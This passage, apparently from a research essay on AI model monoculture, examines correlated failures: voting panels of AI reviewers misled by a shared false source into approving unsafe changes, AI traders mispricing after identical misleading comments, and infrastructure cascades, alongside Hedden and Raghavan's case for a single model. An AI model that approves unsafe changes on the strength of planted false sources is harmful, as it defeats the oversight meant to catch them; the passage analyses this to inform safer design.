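When all the reviewers read the same false source, it misled each one about nine times in ten, whichever model the reviewer was. The chance that at least two of three approve is then 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or 97.2%. Groups of five or seven that all read the false source approved every unsafe change by majority vote. Separate sources also made the error visible, since the reviewers disagreed in 91% of cases, compared with 26% when they shared a source.

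The simulation shows that using different models is no substitute for using different data. It can't show that one model with separate sources is as safe as three different models, because He and Yu left faults in the model family out of this comparison. Such a fault would defeat three copies of one model whatever data they read.

Ross and colleagues saw a related effect with real models in a simulated market. When the models had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market full of AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in one where traders bought and sold at random. Each of these markets contained only one model family, but they also give a formula for mixed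 groups. Mixing families removes the correlation that comes from shared design and training, but not the correlation that comes from a shared environment.

In the interdependent networks, a false weather forecast that every model family uses could disable every node at once. The five families would then fail together, and the surviving share would be zero instead of 64%.

### The case for a single model

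Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture, the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a kind, is less harmful than its critics suppose. They warn against relying on the analogy with agriculture, where one disease can destroy an entire crop. Most of their argument concerns hiring.

In a cascade, a shared fault reduces the number of nodes that survive, and the first failures cause more. Hedden and Raghavan's argument about monoculture in hiring therefore doesn't carry over to cascades, because it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. They are replying to critics who fear that an applicant whom one employer's algorithm rejects will be rejected everywhere. They argue that if one firm hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, so the same number of people will be without work whichever algorithms employers use.

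Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single system can contain several models, and this argument carries over better. They simulated employers who choose among 1,000 candidates using imperfect scores. Employers who all used the average of many independent scores hired slightly better people than employers who each used their own score. Those who all used one unaveraged score did worst.

An operator could apply this to infrastructure by running three model families at every node and acting on the majority. All nodes would then be identical, but they would fail only if at least two families did. If each family independently has a 10% chance of a fault in each period, that happens in 2.8% of periods. A network with three matched families at separate nodes collapses equally often, but a fault in just one family also leaves half of its nodes not working. The same fault does no damage when every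 node runs all three families.

The combined arrangement needs three times as many instances, and the voting software becomes a new component that every node shares. Majority voting can also make decisions worse. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models. On hard questions, a vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Among models of similar accuracy, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points in one test.

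Hedden and Raghavan also expect market forces to limit the harm. If everyone relies on one algorithm, firms have a reason to look for better information elsewhere because finding it would give them an advantage. They cite a result that, when firms can choose freely, the outcome is always at least half as good as the best possible one. A grid operator has a weaker incentive to diversify, because it bears the whole cost of a second model family while much of the benefit goes to other networks that would have collapsed too. Ross and colleagues describe the same conflict, in which each user prefers the most capable model even though everyone would be safer with a more varied population of models.

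Hedden and Raghavan are most convinced by the objection that monoculture hinders learning. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose between two options and always took the one that had done better so far. When everyone shared the same information, an early run of bad luck could make them all abandon the better option for good. Groups that did not share information with each other identified the better option more often. If every operator runs the same model, no one finds out whether another model would have handled a rare emergency better. A second model family provides that comparison, even when its share is too small to prevent a collapse.
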